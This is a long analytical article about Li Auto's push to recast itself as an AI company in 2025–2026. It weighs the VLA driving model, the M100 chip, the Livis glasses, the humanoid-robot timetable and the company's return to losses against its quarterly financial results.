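AI researchers use the word for a harder problem. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, when they may be unable to tell whether it has done what they wanted. Li Auto's staff, by contrast, can watch a recording of a lane change and see whether the car drove properly, and traffic law already settles many of the arguments.

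At the 2023 briefing, Li Xiang too was referring to driving when he talked about the dangers of AI. Nobody minds much if ChatGPT confidently talks nonsense, he said, but a mistake by an AI that controls a car can injure someone. He raised no wider danger in the December 2024 interview, even when he described a machine that would run a household unprompted. He also said little about regulation. In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their driver assistance could do. Li Fusheng's account of the May interview includes no comment from Li Xiang on the new rules. Asked whether smart driving was reaching a plateau, Li Xiang called it "the darkest hour before the dawn".

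### The dispute over VLA

Google DeepMind introduced a VLA model for controlling robots in July 2023, as Wallstreetcn notes, and Li Auto's engineers claim only to have been the first to apply the approach to driving. Some people in robotics doubted that it worked well enough even for robots. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, questioned whether VLA models had enough good real-world data to be reliable.

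Lang replied in a long post on 10 December 2025, which Pandaily's *Li Auto SVP Responds to Unitree Founder's Criticism of VLA Model* (2025) summarises. He argued that a model's design matters less than how well it fits the whole machine, and that large amounts of real-world data decide the outcome. Li Auto had such data from its customers' cars. He said two months of results since the VLA's release had proved it the best available solution for self-driving.

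Two months of the company's own results cannot prove that. His point about data is stronger, since Li Auto had collected 1.2 billion km of driving data by July 2025 and no robot maker has anything similar. But this answers Wang only for cars. Lang wanted to use the same model in robots, and driving data contains almost nothing about how to pick up a cup.

Lang had also argued in July that progress now depended more on fast simulation than on collecting more real data. The two positions are partly compatible, because Li Auto needs real recordings to build its simulator. Li Xiang complicated the argument further in March 2026, when he wrote that AI in the physical world needed vision that truly understands three dimensions, rather than bigger models or more data, according to Huanqiu's *李想称自动驾驶只是物理AI的一个起点* (2026).

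## Losses, reorganisation and robots, 2025 to 2026

Li Auto delivered 406,343 cars in 2025, 19% fewer than the year before, and revenue fell 22% to RMB 112.3 billion. Li Auto's *Unaudited Financial Results for the Quarter and Full Year* (2026) shows an operating loss of RMB 521 million. The company still reported a net profit of RMB 1.1 billion, probably because it earned interest on its cash reserve, which stood at RMB 101.2 billion at the end of the year.

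### The return to losses

In 2025 Li Auto added two battery electric SUVs, the i8 and the cheaper i6. The i8 sold below expectations, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto Uses Two Hours, Chasing AI's "Last Bus"*. Li Auto could not make enough i6s to meet demand until the end of the year.

Li Auto then had to recall the MEGA, the people carrier that had flopped in 2024. It charged the estimated cost to the third quarter of 2025, when it lost RMB 624 million. Yicai's *Li Auto Swings Back to Loss in Third Quarter* describes this as the first loss in 11 quarters and attributes it to the recall and supply bottlenecks. The vehicle margin, the share of car revenue left after the cost of making the cars, fell from 19.4% to 15.5% in that quarter. The drop is worth about RMB 1 billion on car sales of RMB 25.9 billion, so the recall could explain the whole loss.

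It cannot explain the much larger losses that followed in 2026:

| Quarter | Deliveries | Revenue (RMB billion) | Vehicle margin | Net result (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 93,211 | 27.4 | 15.5% | −624 |
| Q4 2025 | 109,194 | 28.8 | 16.8% | +20 |
| Q1 2026 | 95,142 | 23.0 | 6.1% | −2,276 |
| Q2 2026 | 98,330 | 25.7 | 9.4% | −1,705 |
| Q3 2026 | 99,964 | 28.8 | 15.3% | −310 |
| Q4 2026 (company forecast) | 110,000–115,000 | 31.7–33.1 | | |

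Deliveries barely changed between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but Li Auto's average revenue per car fell from about RMB 278,000 to RMB 226,000. The i6 pulled the average down, and the L-series SUVs were due for replacement, which usually means discounts. The average recovered to RMB 271,000 by the third quarter of 2026 as new models arrived. The new L9 came out in the spring, the L8 in June, the L6 in July, and a new MEGA and the i9, a large battery electric SUV, in September.

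In March 2026 Li Xiang aimed for growth of more than 20% for the year, or at least 487,600 cars. Deliveries in the first three quarters plus the forecast for the fourth come to between 403,400 and 408,400, close to the 2025 total. The fourth-quarter forecast looks achievable. Li Auto delivered 29,025 cars in October and 45,250 in November, so it needs about 35,700 in December to reach the low end of the forecast.

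A flat year was a fair result in a bad market. Chinese retail car sales fell 21.7% in the first nine months, according to *Li Auto October Deliveries Fall 8.6% Year Over Year to 29,025* (EconoTimes, 2026). But some rivals still grew fast. Leapmotor, which sells much cheaper cars, delivered 310,100 in the third quarter, 78% more than a year earlier, according to *理想汽车三季度亏损收窄至3.1亿元 四季度月均交付需超4万辆* (凤凰网, 2026).

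Battery electric cars made up more than half of Li Auto's sales by November, though the company had made its name with range extenders. Deliveries of the MEGA also recovered, from several hundred a month in 2024 to more than 3,000 a month in October and November. Li Auto had cut its price from the original RMB 559,800 to RMB 509,800. Management told analysts that it expected a profit in the fourth quarter, but losses for the first nine months had already reached RMB 4.3 billion.

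### Glasses and the January meeting

Li Xiang kept the AI programme going throughout. On the day he reported the first loss, in November 2025, he announced that Li Auto would again be run like a start-up and would focus on embodied AI, according to Wallstreetcn (2025). He also promised that a system built on the company's own chip, the M100, would reach customers in 2026.

The first new product was Livis, a pair of glasses that Li Auto launched in December 2025 at RMB 1,999 (about $285). They weigh 36 grams and can take photos and video, play sound, answer questions through the voice assistant Lixiang Tongxue and control some functions of the owner's car. Li Xiang had said a year earlier that he wanted the assistant on glasses.

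The glasses have made no visible difference to the accounts. Li Auto's revenue from everything except cars fell slightly in the first quarter of 2026, the glasses' first full quarter on sale. Selling even 100,000 pairs would have brought in only about RMB 200 million, less than 1% of the company's total revenue that quarter.

On 26 January 2026 Li Xiang called an unannounced online meeting of all staff and spent most of its nearly two hours talking about where AI was going. He said 2026 was the last chance for any company that wanted to become a leader in AI, and that L4 driving would certainly arrive by 2028 at the latest. He expected at most three companies in the world to develop foundation models, chips, operating systems and embodied AI all at once, and Li Auto was to be one of them. He said the company would also make humanoid robots, with products coming soon, and might rehire people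 who had left for robotics start-ups.

This went well beyond his plan of May 2025, when he had thought it more realistic to build on DeepSeek's freely available models. Li Auto's research and development spending changed much less, from RMB 11.3 billion in 2025 to an expected RMB 12 billion or so in 2026. That increase of about 6% is small for a year that was supposed to be the last chance. Half of the spending went to AI in 2025, and roughly half was expected to in 2026. The company also spent $694 million, or about RMB 4.7 billion, buying back shares between March and late November, a little more than it would have spent on AI in the first nine months of the year.

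### R&D as a body

Li Auto reorganised its research and development around the idea of building a "silicon-based human". Gasgoo lists four groups:

- The organ group is responsible for chips, data sets and operating systems.
- The brain group develops perception, AI models and the computing infrastructure behind them.
- The software body group makes agents (AI programs that carry out tasks) and the tools for building them.
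- The hardware body group makes the machines, with cars and robots under the same management.

A separate evaluation team checks the work of the agents and robots. Li Auto calls it the "immune system".

The aim was to stop training a separate model for each application. A shared model can save money and let an improvement in the car carry over to a robot, but it also makes teams depend on each other. An engineer working on city driving now has to wait for the model team, whose output determines what the car can do. Gasgoo reports that the time for each round of training the driving model fell from two weeks to one day, which suggests that the change helped, although faster computers or smaller updates could also explain the drop.

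Keeping evaluation separate from development is sensible, since developers have a reason to judge their own work favourably. But the evaluation team still reports within Li Auto, and outsiders cannot tell from its existence how well the products perform.

### The M100 and Livis Day

The M100 went into mass production in May 2026, four years after Li Auto started its chip project. Li Xiang chose to make a chip rather than buy one from Nvidia or Qualcomm because he expected future competition to depend on designing chips and models together.

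The M100 uses a dataflow design, which carries out each operation as soon as its data arrive, instead of working through a list of instructions as an ordinary processor does. This suits neural networks, which repeat the same kinds of calculation on large blocks of data. At its peak, one M100 can perform 1,280 trillion operations a second, compared with 254 trillion for the Nvidia Orin-X found in many earlier cars. The top version of the L9, the L9 Livis, has two M100s. How well a car drives itself also depends on the model that runs on the chip.

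The M100 chip runs the driving software in the car however Li Auto trained that software, so Gasgoo's *Li Xiang Talks AI, A Chasm Behind Him?* overstates the risk when it warns that the chip could become the company's most expensive "brick" if training on simulated data fails. Gasgoo's worry about large-scale use was more reasonable in June, when few of the chips were on the road. By late November Li Auto had installed more than 210,000, as 孙 reported in *理想汽车Q3毛利率环比回升、营收同比增长5.4%* (2026), though in fewer cars than that, since some have two.

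Li Xiang presented the software on 15 June at the company's Livis Day event. He argued that today's smart cars are still collections of functions, and set three tests for real embodied AI. It must protect people better than a human driver would, complete tasks by itself (which his own cars could not yet do), and work more efficiently than people do.

The company also announced two language models. Mind-Pro powers the assistant in the L9 Livis. Li Auto said it was in the industry's "first tier" on several benchmarks, a vaguer claim than the top-three place in China that Li Xiang had wanted in 2024. Mind-Edge is designed to run entirely inside the car. It continuously monitors its surroundings and can operate the car's hardware, and Li Auto promises that none of the data leaves the vehicle.

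Li Auto had a new version of its driving VLA, now called MACH VLA. 凤凰网's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026) gives its response time as 0.28 seconds and describes this as better than a Formula 1 driver's, but the same article gives the driver's time as 0.25 seconds, which is faster. The system does respond faster than an ordinary person, who takes 0.45 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels almost 6 metres in the 0.17 seconds saved, which matches the reduction in braking distance that Li Auto claimed.

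### Whether the driving upgrades arrived

At Livis Day the company promised a new version of MACH VLA in the third quarter. It said the system would match version 14 of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), in the fourth quarter.

Li Auto met the first deadline. On 10 September Li Xiang announced that the company was starting to roll out MACH VLA 2.0 to existing cars with its more advanced driving hardware, which have nearly a million owners, according to 第一财经's *理想汽车李想：马赫VLA 2.0开始陆续推送至已交付AD Max车型* (2026).

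The second promise is harder to judge, partly because Li Auto did not specify how it would measure equality with Tesla. It planned to start releasing MACH VLA 2.5 in November as part of a larger software update. A separate update for older cars, described in *理想汽车推送OTA 8.7版本 智驾、座舱及电动体验多项升级* (闫, 2026), went out on 11 November. It let drivers choose between a standard and an "efficient" driving style, give more complicated spoken commands, and tell the car through the Livis glasses which space to park in. These additions are useful, but they don't show that the car drives as well as a Tesla. A fair test would compare how often drivers of each car have to intervene on the same roads.

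Gasgoo doubted in June that Li Auto could catch up in six months, because Tesla collects data from millions of cars and Huawei supplies its system to many carmakers. It described Li Auto's assisted-driving mileage as "orders of magnitude" behind but gave no figures. Li Auto has nearly a million suitable cars on the road, so its fleet is unlikely to be that much smaller, though Tesla has been collecting data for longer.

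### The robot timetable

In May 2026 Li Xiang set out a longer plan on the talk show *Luo Yonghao's Crossroads*. He called self-driving the first half of embodied AI and general-purpose humanoid robots the second half, and divided each into three stages:

| | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving | L2, 2018–2023 | L3, 2023–2028 | L4, 2028–2033 |
| Humanoid robots | Abilities of a 6-year-old, 2030–2035 | Abilities of a 12-year-old, 2035–2040 | Abilities of an 18-year-old, from 2040 until about the arrival of AGI |

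The adult robot and AGI are therefore both due some time after 2040. The L3 stage supposedly began in 2023, yet Gasgoo described China's car industry in 2026 as still moving into it. If the later stages slip by as much, the first childlike robots would arrive around 2033. Comparing robots with children also makes progress hard to check, because a six-year-old can tidy a room full of unfamiliar objects, which is very hard for a robot, but cannot be left in charge of a kitchen.

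In December 2024 Li Xiang had argued that a company that had not solved L4 driving should not attempt anything harder. The timetable partly follows that order, since L4 begins two years before the first robots. But the stages overlap, and Li Auto had already started work on two robots, a humanoid and a wheeled robot for factories and commercial sites. He justified the earlier start on the grounds that robots and cars both need perception, decision-making and control. He also thought that in ten years 90% of the people buying L4 cars and household robots would be the same people.

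A robot still learns little about handling objects from driving data, and Li Xiang's choice of factories as the first market partly allows for this. Automatic vehicles already move goods around factories while people load and unload them, and he expected the first successful robots to have a simple arm and do both jobs.

In January Li Xiang told staff to expect robot products soon, but by November the company's plans were closer to his 2024 position. Ma Donghui, Li Auto's president, told analysts that it would put several hundred wheeled robots into factories in 2027, starting with car and parts plants. Research on two-legged robots would continue as a longer-term project. Driving, chips, batteries and motors had priority for research funding, and Li Auto was in no hurry to sell robots to consumers.

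### Staff, critics and the share price

After the January meeting, many employees wrote on the company's internal network that they had not understood what Li Xiang was talking about or why he had called the meeting. Sun Shaojun, founder of the car information business Carfans, told Gasgoo that the speech had little to do with most people's immediate work, in a company that had always run on short-term targets. At the time, Li Auto was planning to close about 100 underperforming shops, and its sales staff had good reason to want to hear about the closures instead.

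Several senior managers had left since the second half of 2025, and the self-driving team lost the most, according to Gasgoo's *AI and Embodied Intelligence Are Not a Diversion for Li Auto* (2026). This is more serious than confusion among the staff, because Li Xiang's plan depends on the driving technology coming first. The new structure and the move to a shared model may have made some of these people easier to replace, but he was hoping to win former employees back.

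Critics outside the company told Li Xiang that carmakers should just build cars. Shortly before Livis Day, he replied that people who watched the event would think Li Auto was "doubling down on our core business". In his view, the car is the first AI robot to enter the physical world, so better AI makes a better car.

The accounts only partly support the critics. Li Auto was already spending nearly half its research budget on AI in 2024, when it made a profit of RMB 8.0 billion. The change in 2025 was an RMB 8.7 billion fall in gross profit, the money left after the direct cost of what it sold. In the first half of 2026, the company would have made an operating loss even without any AI spending. Whether AI distracted management is harder to measure. Sun thinks the reverse happened, and that poor sales of the MEGA and i8 forced Li Xiang back to the car business and delayed his AI plans.

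There is little evidence for Li Xiang's reply either. Gasgoo puts monthly usage of the VLA driving software at 80% at the end of 2025, but using a feature that comes with a car is different from choosing the car because of it. In November, Ma credited Li Auto's new battery for orders for the new i6 and MEGA being well above those for the previous versions. The company attributes the recovery in its margin to selling a different mix of models. Making its own chips may lower costs and reduce its dependence on suppliers, as Li Xiang argues, but the published figures do not show this effect separately.

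Li Auto's Hong Kong shares rose from HK$64.85 at the end of 2025 to HK$76.85 on 14 May, then fell to HK$41.38 on 24 November, about a third of their 2021 listing price. They fell on each of the two days after Livis Day, though two days of trading are weak evidence. Morningstar's *Li Auto Stuck in Red Despite Sales Growth* (2026) attributes the year's decline to doubts about when the company would return to profit, so investors may have sold the shares even if they liked the AI plans.

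### Testing the "AI company" label

Li Auto earns nearly all its money from cars. In the third quarter of 2026, vehicle sales brought in RMB 27.1 billion of its RMB 28.8 billion in revenue, or 94%. The other 6% includes services and accessories, so it too comes mostly from people who own its cars. Part of a car's price covers the chip and the driving software, but Li Auto does not report that part separately.

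Research spending is the best argument for the label. Li Auto spent RMB 3.1 billion on research and development in the quarter, a little over 10% of revenue, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto’s Q3 Revenue Reaches 28.83 Billion Yuan* (2026). If half of that went to AI, as planned for the year, the company spent about 5% of revenue on AI research. It now has its own chip, driving model and language models, which few carmakers can match. But the share of research money going to AI has hardly changed since Li Xiang first declared Li Auto an AI company in December 2024. He also decides which spending counts as AI, and the company has published no breakdown.

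Li Auto uses the language of AI with investors too. In the March 2026 results, Li Xiang referred to an "AI-native R&D system" and his finance chief to the "immense opportunities in embodied AI". But Li Auto's *Unaudited Financial Results for the Quarter Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) says that the company "designs, develops, manufactures, and sells premium smart electric vehicles", the same words it used in 2023. This business description lists range extenders, electric vehicle technology and "smart vehicle solutions" as the focus of the company's own development, and does not mention AI. Li Auto had updated the description to include its newer battery electric SUVs, although companies often leave such paragraphs unchanged for years.

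In his own statement on the November deliveries, Li Xiang similarly wrote about sales of the MEGA and i6, in-house technology, and providing more families with a "mobile home", according to 凤凰网's *理想汽车11月交付45250辆，MEGA连续三月领跑50万元以上MPV* (2026). He did not mention AI or robots.
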